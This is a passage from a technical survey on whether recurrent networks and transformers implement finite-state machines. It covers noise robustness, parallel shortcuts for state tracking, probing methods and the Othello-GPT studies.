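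The form of the noise matters as well as its size. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so at every step it could move the network to any state. Maass and Sontag showed that a network with such noise can't even recognise the strings that begin with 0, because the influence of the first symbol fades as the string grows, until the answer is little better than a guess. Nor can it recognise parity, which depends on every symbol. But the theorem concerns strings of unlimited length, and for strings of practical length the noise may be too weak to matter.

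### Weights large enough to restore a state

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculated how large a network's weights must be to keep its states distinct. They built second-order networks by hand, with one unit for each DFA state and another for the answer. The current state's unit should be near 1 and the other state units near 0. All the programmed weights are H or −H, and each unit has a bias of −H/2.

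If we ignore leakage from the other units, a signal x becomes

1/(1 + exp(H(1 − 2x)/2))

at the next step. Starting from a weakened signal of 0.8, the value of H decides whether the network loses or restores it:

| Step | H = 3 | H = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.93 |

With H = 3, every signal drifts to 0.5, and the network loses its state. With H = 6, signals above 0.5 move towards 0.93 and signals below 0.5 move towards 0.07. The change occurs at H = 4, where the curve's slope at 0.5 passes 1.

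A larger H is needed when leakage adds up. With H = 6, a unit that receives no signal still outputs about 0.05. If fifty DFA states lead to the same state on the same symbol, that state's unit receives fifty of these leaks, and their sum is far more than the 0.5 needed to switch it on. Omlin and Giles's worst-case condition then requires an H above 15. For most random DFAs, however, an H of about 6 was enough, whatever the number of states. Omlin and Giles encoded a random 100-state DFA and tested the network on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. It made many errors with small values of H, improved sharply between 5 and 6, and made none above 6.3.

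These guarantees are for constructed networks. Ordinary training on short strings does not require such large weights, and Omlin and Giles attribute trained networks' errors on longer strings to unstable hidden states.

### How a flip-flop keeps its two values

Circuits are continuous systems too. A flip-flop holds a voltage, and the bit in the netlist is already the result of an abstraction map from voltages to 0 and 1. Chip designers make sure this map works before any analyst chooses which flip-flops count as state.

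The gates in a one-volt chip might treat inputs below 0.3 volts as 0 and inputs above 0.7 as 1, but produce outputs below 0.1 or above 0.9. This 0.2-volt difference on each side is the noise margin. The next gate removes any smaller disturbance by drawing a fresh output from the power supply, so small errors don't add up along a path. Inside a flip-flop, two inverting gates in a loop restore each other's signals. Their combined response has the same shape as Omlin and Giles's curve for H = 6, with two stable values and an unstable balance point between them.

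While a gate switches, its voltage passes through values that represent neither 0 nor 1. These values don't affect the stored state because the flip-flops sample their inputs only at the clock tick, after the signals have settled.

Thermal noise in a chip has no strict maximum either, so Maass and Sontag's result applies to the parity circuit in principle. If the stored bit flips by accident with probability e at each tick, the probability of a correct answer after n ticks is 1/2 + (1 − 2e)^n/2. For e = 10^−20 and a clock of one gigahertz, the chance of a wrong answer after ten years is about 0.3%. With e = 0.001, the answer is nearly random after a few thousand ticks, so the same two-state machine still describes the device but isn't useful for predicting its output over a long run.

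The two-value description can also fail when an input changes too close to a clock tick, that is, within the setup and hold times. The flip-flop may then stay near its balance point for a while, which is called metastability. The chance that it has still not settled to 0 or 1 falls exponentially with time. Designers therefore usually pass an outside signal through two flip-flops in a row, which gives the first one a full clock period to settle.

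Without this protection, a controller can make transitions that are not in its state-transition graph. In the idle-run-finish controller from the earlier sections, both flip-flops read the input d. Suppose d changes from 0 to 1 just as the clock ticks in run. If q1 takes in the new value and q0 the old one, the controller enters code 11, which the search from reset never found. If the reverse happens, it goes straight from run to idle and skips finish. Both errors can occur even though the netlist and the extraction are correct, because the graph is valid only if every input has one definite value at each tick, and here d does not.

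### Networks that learn something else

Trained networks have no comparable design rules. Blair and Pollack trained networks with two hidden units on Tomita's original example strings for his seven grammars. They then approximated the hidden states with a 200 × 200 grid and a 500 × 500 grid and applied their splitting procedure to each. If a network really behaves as a DFA, the size of the largest machine should settle down as the grid becomes finer. These are the results when each network had first learned its training strings:

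| Grammar | States in the minimal DFA | Coarser grid | Finer grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| 4 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

Five of the seven networks had apparently learned languages that no DFA recognises. With more training, the networks for grammars 4 and 6 matched the minimal DFAs, while the other three remained irregular after 10,000 passes through the data. The change could be abrupt. Between two successive passes, the weights of the grammar 4 network moved a distance of only 0.004, and the largest machine shrank from 2,564 states to four. Results from two grids aren't a proof, as Blair and Pollack acknowledge, and Tomita's training sets are very small. But fitting the examples clearly didn't require a finite set of states. Relying on clusters is also risky, because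 the hidden states of the grammar 5 network formed no obvious groups even though the splitting procedure found a seven-state machine.

These networks trained without noise, so nothing forced them to meet Casey's robustness condition. LSTMs depart from the theorems in another way, because part of their memory has no upper limit. An LSTM updates each memory value c by

c(t+1) = a·c(t) + b·g

where the gates a and b lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. If a and b are close to 1, and g is close to 1 on a 0 and to −1 on a 1, then c counts the surplus of 0s. The counts 0, 1, 2 and so on are well separated, and there is room for as many as the network needs. The theorems of Casey and of Maass and Orponen don't apply, because they require a bounded space.

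Nothing pulls such a counter's value c back to the nearest whole number, so errors accumulate. If a is 0.999 instead of 1, the network loses 63% of a stored count over 1,000 steps. Even with perfect gates, a 32-bit floating-point number can't count by ones beyond 2^24, about 16.8 million. Below that limit, describing the network as adding and subtracting one is far better than describing it as a DFA with millions of states.

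A bounded network can count too, by using smaller and smaller differences. Suppose h starts at 1, halves on every 0 and doubles on every 1. It returns to 1 when the numbers of 0s and 1s match. After seven 0s, h is below 0.01, and noise of that size would hide the count. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe trained networks that process languages requiring such counting through the path of their hidden values, which don't settle into separate regions. Maass and Orponen proved that noise must eventually make this strategy fail, but the network can still be correct on every string tested.

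Noise can even drive a computation. Torre and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), trained recurrent networks to reproduce the output statistics of hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. Without input, each trained network settled to a single point, rather than having a stable point for each state. Random input kept it moving around a closed loop, with slow stretches where noise dominated and fast, nearly deterministic jumps between them. A small group of units started the jumps. Labeling the slow stretches as states would give a useful summary, but the network stays in each stretch only temporarily and can't leave it without noise. Casey's theorem doesn't cover this case because it concerns networks that must give the right answer despite noise.

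### Training for stable regions

If robustness to noise produces separate regions, training with noise should encourage them. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added a little noise to the activation function while training networks on regular languages. The units moved towards their extreme values, and the hidden states formed clusters with deterministic transitions. The networks remained stable on arbitrarily long strings and recovered after random disturbances. Long training alone may sometimes be enough. Manolios and Fanelli (1994) reported in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* that their networks could eventually become true finite automata.

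Ginn and colleagues' penalty on how much an update magnifies differences has a similar purpose, but it can be too strong. If every symbol brought all hidden states closer together by a fixed factor, the network would behave like the halving network and forget everything except recent input. A parity network has to pull hidden states together within each region while keeping the two regions apart.

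Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, trained a tanh network with only two hidden units to add binary numbers. The network reads one pair of bits at a time, starting with the least significant, and outputs one bit of the sum. It never receives the carry as input, so it has to store the carry in its hidden state. A Mealy machine needs two states for this task, one for each value of the carry. Anselmi's network computes its output from the hidden state alone, like a Moore machine, so it has to distinguish four combinations of carry and output bit.

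Anselmi added a penalty called the repulsive dead-zone loss to the training objective. The error then fell suddenly to zero, even when the training set contained only the 16 sums of the numbers 0 to 3. Anselmi proved that solutions with two, three and four hidden units add numbers of any length without error. In the stable solutions, a gap separates the regions, and every update maps each region into the interior of itself or another region. A small error therefore can't push the network's state out of its region, just as a small voltage error can't change a stored bit.

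The proof also covers small changes to the weights, so these solutions occupy a positive volume of weight space and don't need infinite precision. Training can still miss them, as it did with the networks for grammars 2, 3 and 7 that stayed irregular for 10,000 passes, so Anselmi's inference that a properly optimised network "inevitably converges" to one of them doesn't follow. For a network that does reach such a solution, the proof answers Kolen's objection, because it establishes the regions and their transitions for every possible input without relying on a sample of hidden states.

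## How transformers compute states without carrying them forward

Clustering and partitioning both rely on a recurrent network's update rule, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. Suppose an analyst treats the last-layer vector at each position as a hidden state. Each of these vectors is computed from the whole prefix, because attention in every layer adds a weighted mix of the previous layer's vectors at the current and earlier positions. The vector at position 8 is therefore not a function of the vector at position 7 and the eighth symbol.

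The analyst could instead treat everything the transformer has stored about the prefix as one large state. This state has an update rule, because each new symbol only adds vectors to it. But it is a complete record of the input, so two different prefixes never lead to the same state. An abstraction map can therefore assign each record to the DFA state that the recorded string leads to. The transitions then match by construction, whatever the transformer does with the record, so the analyst has only the outputs left to check.

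For a transformer, "state" usually means a prefix-dependent quantity that an analyst can read from the vector at a particular position and layer. A "transition" is a relation between the values at neighbouring positions, and the network may not have computed one value from the other. L* avoids this problem because it uses only the network's answers to queries, but it can't show how the network arrives at those answers.

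Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* why a transformer that tries to update a state step by step soon runs out of layers. Each position can use only what earlier positions computed in lower layers, so every update moves the state up at least one layer. With 32 layers, a transformer can make about 32 updates. To illustrate the difficulty of tracking a state, they played a guessing game with Gemini 3, in its fast mode, asking it to think of a number from 1 to 100. It answered that the number was lower than 60, then lower than 41, then higher than 70. To play consistently, the model needed to keep track of the remaining range, even if it hadn't picked a number.

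### Parity in three layers

A two-state machine takes eight steps to find the parity of eight bits. But XOR gives the same result however we group the bits, so a network can combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. In the table below, each position combines its value with the value one place to its left in layer 1, two places to its left in layer 2 and four places to its left in layer 3. If no position exists that far to the left, the value stays the same.

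| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 1 (last 2 bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 2 (last 4 bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 3 (last 8 bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is the sequence of states the parity machine would go through, with 1 for odd. Position 8 combines the parity of bits 5 to 8 with the parity of bits 1 to 4, which position 4 computed one layer earlier, so it never uses the answer at position 7. A thousand bits would take ten layers this way.

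### Combining transitions instead of states

The same grouping works for any FSM if the network combines functions instead of states. Each input defines a function that gives the next state for every possible current state. Here are two inputs to the idle-run-finish controller from the netlist sections, followed by their combined effect:

| Inputs | From idle | From run | From finish |
|---|---|---|---|
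| s = 1, d = 0 | run | run | idle |
| s = 0, d = 1 | idle | finish | idle |
| The first, then the second | finish | finish | idle |

Suppose the next two inputs are s = 0, d = 0 and then s = 1, d = 0. A network can compute each input's effect on every state in parallel, because neither calculation depends on the controller's current state. Combining the two effects shows that the controller ends in run whatever state it started in.

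Halfway through this calculation, the network holds functions from states to states. A three-state machine has 27 possible functions of this kind, so an analyst who expects one of three values may search the middle layers for the wrong thing.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can simulate any FSM this way using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. They call such a solution a shortcut because its depth grows more slowly than the number of steps it replaces. The required width depends on the number of states.

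Their construction uses a simplified architecture and different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed both limitations with a single set of weights and a block of layers that repeats more often for longer inputs. They calculate that 32 layers are enough to recognize any regular language on strings of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers are enough for up to 440,000, or about four extra layers each time the length doubles.

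### Machines that need no extra depth

For many FSMs, the depth doesn't have to grow. A transformer can find parity in one layer by attending equally to every position to count the 1s so far, then checking whether the count is odd. It can also simulate a memory cell in one layer by attending to the most recent position that wrote to the cell.

According to the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, every FSM breaks down into simple components, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. The components form a cascade, in which each influences only later ones, as the low bit of the modulo-4 counter influences the high bit. The number of components depends on the machine, not the length of the input. Liu and colleagues used the theorem to show that a fixed number of layers is enough for each "solvable" machine, one that needs only memory cells and counters that wrap around.

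Tracking the order of five objects is the standard example of a problem that doesn't break down this way. Suppose we perform a shuffle p, then a shuffle q, then the reverse of p, then the reverse of q. If p and q have the same effect in either order, every object ends up where it began. Otherwise some objects may have moved. Now suppose we perform p and its reverse only if condition A holds, and q and its reverse only if condition B holds. If either condition fails, the remaining shuffles cancel out. The objects can move only if A and B are both true, so the sequence computes a logical AND.

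The result is also a shuffle, so it can replace p or q in a longer sequence to build an AND of ANDs. With three or four objects this soon stops working, because the only results still possible are shuffles whose order doesn't matter. With five objects it can be repeated without limit. David Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking five objects is therefore as hard as evaluating any circuit whose depth grows logarithmically with the size of its input.

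A transformer with a fixed number of layers resembles a circuit of fixed depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes its layers as parallel stages of computation, and a longer input widens these stages without adding more. If such a transformer could track five objects over sequences of any length, fixed-depth circuits with majority gates could do everything that logarithmic-depth circuits can. Complexity theorists generally believe this is false, but they have no proof.

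### Shortcuts that training finds

Liu and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds shortcuts by training transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The machines included the five-object task, and success on it doesn't contradict the theory because the sequence length was fixed. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued.

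The transformers trained on parity did worse when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s in the test strings. In random strings of 100 fair bits, the number of 1s is almost always between 35 and 65. A network that counts the 1s first has to learn separately which counts are odd, and few of its training examples have a count of 80. The transformers' accuracy fell for rarely seen counts and for strings longer than those in training. LSTMs stayed perfectly accurate in both tests.

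The two-state machine has no variable for the number of 1s, so an analyst studying it would have no reason to expect errors at unusual counts. Similarly, an analyst could not have predicted the errors on long strings from the parity machines that L* extracted from transformers.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for the algorithm that trained models use to track state. They generated a million sequences, each with 100 shuffles of three or five objects, and trained language models to give the order of the objects after each shuffle. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model.

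They found two algorithms. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring blocks of shuffles, as in the eight-bit table. The parity-associative algorithm also uses the fact that any shuffle can be made by a series of swaps, and that the number of swaps for a given shuffle is either always even or always odd. The model first works out whether the total is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combines blocks to find which of the remaining orders is correct.

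Interventions helped distinguish these algorithms from each other and from step-by-step updating. Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a sequence, which changed the final order. They then restored the original vectors for the first few positions at one layer and checked whether the original answer returned. In the eight-bit table, undoing a change to the first bit before layer 1 requires restoring only position 1. After layer 1 it requires restoring positions 1 and 2, after layer 2 positions 1 to 4, and after layer 3 all eight. If a model updated its state step by step, the number of positions to restore would grow by one per layer instead of doubling.

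Some of the trained models showed the doubling pattern. In others, restoring the same positions in the middle layers brought back part of the original answer but left the parity wrong, as the parity-associative algorithm predicts. Several other observations fit this division:

- In the parity-associative models, some early attention heads focused on the odd shuffles. Li and colleagues found no such heads in the associative models.
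- The parity-associative models learned parity for the full training length before they learned the exact order. The associative models learned both together.
- On longer sequences, the parity-associative models kept getting parity right after they had begun to get the order wrong. In the associative models, both failed at the same length, which was usually greater.

Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updating. They warn that a model could show all the signs of an algorithm without implementing exactly that algorithm, so the evidence is more reliable for ruling out candidate algorithms than for confirming one.

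Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, but learned the other one if Li and colleagues first trained them to predict parity. The correct FSM for five objects has 120 states with either algorithm, so it does not show which one a model uses or at what sequence length the model will start to fail.

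### Writing the state down

A language model can carry a state forward by writing it in its output. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the first layer can then use a result from the last layer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers can recognise every regular language if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number grows only logarithmically, the written steps add little power.

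An analyst can also test how a model uses the states it writes. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), Zhang, Du and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model to write the state after every input, on tasks with 60 states each. The model found the next state by combining the last written state with the next input. Most neurons in its final layer each responded to the various combinations of state and input that led to one particular next state.

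Accuracy fell to 1.7% when the last written state was wrong, but a wrong state earlier in the written record made almost no difference. A model that follows the transition rule should fail like this, because in these tasks a wrong current state always leads to a wrong next state. This behavior is much closer to that of an FSM than anything in the single-pass models.

Even so, the model didn't learn a rule that works at every length. After training on sequences of up to 20 inputs, it was 99% accurate at length 20, 24% at length 24 and 0% at length 30, while an LSTM remained 100% accurate. At each step, the model has to find the right input as well as apply the transition, and its errors on longer sequences may come from failing to find the input.

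Some recent designs feed back a vector instead of a written token. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that passes the final vector for each token to part of the network that processes the next one. On sequences eight times as long as those in training, it tracked swaps of five objects with 97% accuracy, compared with under 1% for an ordinary transformer. Feeding the vector back only once every four tokens cut accuracy on sequences of 64 swaps from 100% to 20%. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that similar feedback let a two-layer model solve the five-object task at every length in its training range. This feedback gives an analyst a vector to follow from symbol to symbol, but the networks can no longer process all the tokens of a training text at once.

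### Tracking variables in code

In most of these experiments, the training data gave the correct state after every input, but ordinary text rarely does. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, turned the five-object task into Python sessions in which commands shuffle the values of five variables and an occasional print statement reveals one of them. The models learned by predicting the next token, as language models normally do.

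A pretrained transformer with 0.6 billion parameters learned to track simple swaps when print statements were frequent, but its accuracy fell as the print statements became rarer. It never learned to track arbitrary shuffles. Siems and colleagues also trained smaller models from scratch on sessions of up to 64 commands. The transformer failed, but a version of DeltaNet, a recurrent model with a linear update, tracked the variables perfectly, even in longer sessions.

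DeltaNet stores a matrix H and updates it by

H(t) = (I − βkkᵀ)H(t−1) + βkvᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and the current token determines the number β and the vectors k and v, with k of length 1. If β is 2 and k is (1, −1)/√2, the expression in brackets swaps two rows of H, which is just what a swap of two variables requires. The usual DeltaNet limits β to at most 1, so it can erase information in the direction of k but can't swap rows. That version failed the task.

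In the successful model, one head in layer 12 consistently set β close to 2. Siems and colleagues reduced the range of β for each head in that layer in turn, and accuracy dropped only when they changed that head. They had found where the model keeps its state, much as a hardware analyst identifies a state register.

Real programs are harder because some transitions are hidden. If a program swaps two variables depending on a random number, the model can track only the probability of each arrangement. Each later print statement rules out some arrangements, and the remaining probabilities then need rescaling to add up to 1. A linear update can't rescale them. Siems and colleagues constructed sequences in which the stored values halve every cycle until they are too small for the computer to represent.

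### Four levels of difficulty

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses the Krohn-Rhodes components to divide state tracking into four levels. Its benchmark, StateBench, has sequences of 8 to 64,000 assignments to variables. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of up to 256 assignments and tested them on longer ones. The last column is for Gated DeltaNet, a relative of DeltaNet, in the version that allows β up to 2:

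| Level | Example | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values that never change | let x = 4 | Errors beyond the training length | Correct on longer sequences |
| Values that change | x = 4, later x = 2 | Errors beyond the training length | Correct on longer sequences |
| Updates that use the old value | x = x + 5 | Errors beyond the training length | Correct on longer sequences |
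| Swaps | x, y = y, x | Errors even at the training length | Correct up to about ten times the training length |

The first three levels together are the solvable machines, and Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for them. The transformers' errors on these machines arise partly because networks don't always learn what they can represent. Numerical precision also matters. A transformer that stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits is theoretically guaranteed to handle only the first level for inputs of every length, although some rounding methods allow a little more. An idealised transformer whose precision grows slowly with input length can handle all three.

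Rounding can even create states. The version of Gated DeltaNet with β limited to 1 also succeeded at the third level, although earlier work had proved that such a model can't compute parity in exact arithmetic. The benchmark paper describes a construction that uses rounding to avoid this limit. It stores two numbers as multiples of 1/25 and applies an update that, after rounding, takes (9/25, 8/25) to (10/25, 7/25) and back again. These pairs are the two states of the parity machine. Without rounding, a second update would change nothing. It is unclear whether the trained models work this way.

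The researchers also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their performance fell to chance once the inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

### The same automaton from different computations

Four networks could all give the correct parity for every string of up to 100 bits but compute it differently. One updates a hidden state, one combines bits in pairs, one counts the 1s, and one writes down the parity after every bit. L* would extract the same two-state machine from all four if its search stayed within that length. If an analyst flipped the parity that each network had stored or written for the first seven bits, just before it processed the eighth, the first and last networks would give the wrong answer for eight bits. The other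 two would still be correct, because they don't use the parity of the first seven bits to compute the parity of all eight. The machine's transitions therefore describe steps of the computation in only two of the four networks.

The extracted machine still limits what the computation can be, because any network that gives these answers has to distinguish odd from even histories by the time it responds. The machine's transitions also show how much depth the task requires. Suppose an analyst extracts the 120-state machine for five objects from a transformer that answers in a single pass. Unless complexity theorists are wrong about fixed-depth circuits, the transformer must fail on some longer sequence, even if it has matched the machine in every test so far.

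## Probing transformers for latent states

The interventions on shuffled objects in the previous section tested how a transformer combines its inputs. Many researchers start with the simpler question of whether they can read a particular state from the network's activations at all. They choose a variable, such as the current state of a machine they already know, and train a probe, a simple model that predicts the variable from the activations.

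### What a probe's accuracy means

A linear probe gives each possible state s a score

score(s) = w(s) · h + b(s)

where h is the activation vector at one position and layer, and it predicts the state with the highest score. The analyst fits the weights w(s) and b(s) on strings whose states are known and measures accuracy on other strings. The network itself doesn't change. The result is an abstraction map, like a set of clusters, except that the analyst supplied the states in advance.

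High accuracy shows that h contains information about the state in a form the probe can use, but the network may not have computed the state. If h only holds a copy of the last eight bits, for example, a probe with a hidden layer could learn to compute their parity and score 100%. A linear probe could not, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

Even a simple probe can succeed by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this, using tasks that a probe can learn only by memorising. To check a probe that reads parts of speech, the analyst assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, labels every occurrence of the word with it, and trains a second probe on these labels. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the second probe's. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective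 than probes with a hidden layer, at similar accuracy.

Control tasks have problems too. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control, so the best model for the control simply memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The control requires only the identity of the current word, which can usually be read from the activations.

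A probe can also exploit position in the sequence. Early in a game, for example, most squares are empty, so a probe could guess many of them from the move number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to this problem. One control gives all examples at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position.

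Two further baselines are especially useful for latent states. The first is an untrained transformer with the same architecture, since random weights still pass on information about the input. If a probe does equally well on the untrained model, it has found nothing that training created. The second baseline predicts the state directly from the last few symbols, without any network. A state that depends mostly on recent input is easy to read from anything that stores recent input, including the untrained recurrent networks described earlier.

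### Changing the activations

A probe can pass all these controls and still decode information that the network never uses. An intervention tests whether the network uses that information. The analyst changes h so that the probe decodes a different state s′, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether the output matches what the machine would produce in s′.

This tests the outputs of the proposed FSM but not its transitions. To test a transition, the analyst would have to edit the state to s′, feed in another symbol x, and check that the network then behaves as if it were in d(s′, x). A transformer could fail this test even if the edited vector controls its current output. The network that combines bits in pairs would fail in this way.

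### Othello-GPT

The best-known case is a transformer trained on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The board and the player to move determine the legal moves, so together they are a natural state for an FSM. The squares can be filled in about 7 × 10^29 ways, far too many for a state-transition graph, but a probe can read each square separately.

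Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its only input was the names of the squares played, such as "C5". On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of four possible openings. Its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

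They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% for the untrained network, so their accuracy wasn't due only to the probe being more powerful.

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. They adjusted the activations at the last position, layer by layer, until the probe's output matched the new board. They then compared the network's list of legal moves with the moves that are legal on the new board. The edits cut the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, where the network can't have learned its answers by seeing the boards. For those,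 the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. They relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common label for that square and move) | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
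| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", not as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones, so a probe has to XOR ownership with the turn to find the colour, and no linear probe can compute XOR. Colour and ownership labels describe the same board, much as binary and one-hot codes describe the same controller.

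With the right labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the represented board simply by adding a probe direction to the activations. Adding the "mine" direction turned a disc into one of the player's own and reduced the mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. The researchers had to edit several layers, possibly because unedited information from earlier layers was still available to later ones.

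Under the faithfulness test, these edits are strong evidence that the network uses the board to choose its next move. They don't show that it computes each board from the previous one, and with only eight layers, it can't do so for a whole game of up to 60 moves.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello task with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

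### One rule or many

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found what looks like a large collection of local rules, rather than the single disc-flipping rule a programmer would write and apply to every square. Under one of these rules, if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are probably the opponent's. The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and later layers then correct the error.

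Individual neurons also detect patterns that make a particular move legal, such as a diagonal of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end. Lin and colleagues found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each detect a small group of these patterns almost perfectly, and together the groups cover about three quarters of the 1,036 patterns. Switching off these neurons usually made the corresponding move less likely, but in the last layer it made the move more likely, so the last layer seems to suppress moves that earlier layers have promoted too strongly.

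Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to measure how much of the network can be explained by simple rules. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

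Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons that responded to one chosen pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons do roughly what the trees describe, but in most positions the network still predicted the move without them. They also cite Maar (2025), who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't follow local rules.

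The network may not need its representation of the board for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut based on which squares are empty could work. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the network seems to use both methods.

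A collection of local rules can still come from a compact algorithm. One reader of Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also loops through many local checks, and that the loop would be hard to see if a parallel machine ran all the checks at once. Another noted that the transformer has to build each new board from partly finished information about earlier ones. Lin and colleagues say they can't rule out a single succinct algorithm alongside the rules.

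Newer measurements show that Othello-GPT follows the rules less closely late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability the model gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its top prediction. The total rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58.

They also fed it games with an illegal move, for which the FSM has no transition. After such a move, the activations tended to change less from one move to the next. A detector based on this effect ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signal is weak, but finding it required no labelled moves.

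### Building discrete states into a transformer

To use a probe, an analyst must start with a list of states to look for. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) instead made a transformer's activations discrete, so that an analyst could inspect the resulting codes and guess what they stand for. At each chosen point in the network, they replaced the activation vector with the sum of the k most similar vectors from a learned codebook, then trained the network further to work with this restriction.

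They tested the method on a made-up machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, each with ten possible successors. The transformer read the state numbers one digit at a time. With k = 1, individual codes responded to individual states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Each vector had only 128 numbers, fewer than the number of codes they identified.

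When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes with those for another state, the network's predictions almost matched the ones it makes in that state. They had to replace the codes in several layers, as with the edits in Othello-GPT.

The restriction reduced the share of valid transitions from 96.8% in the original network to 63.7% in the version with the clearest codes. With k = 128 the share was 95.8%, but 128 active codes are much harder to read than one. The codes also describe the altered network rather than the original, as with the bottlenecks that Koul and colleagues put into game-playing networks.

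The machine's states were also easy to identify, because the last two input digits determine the state. A baseline that looked only at those digits would identify every state perfectly. The experiment shows that the codes can control the network, but it gives little evidence about states that a network has to infer.

### When the state is a probability

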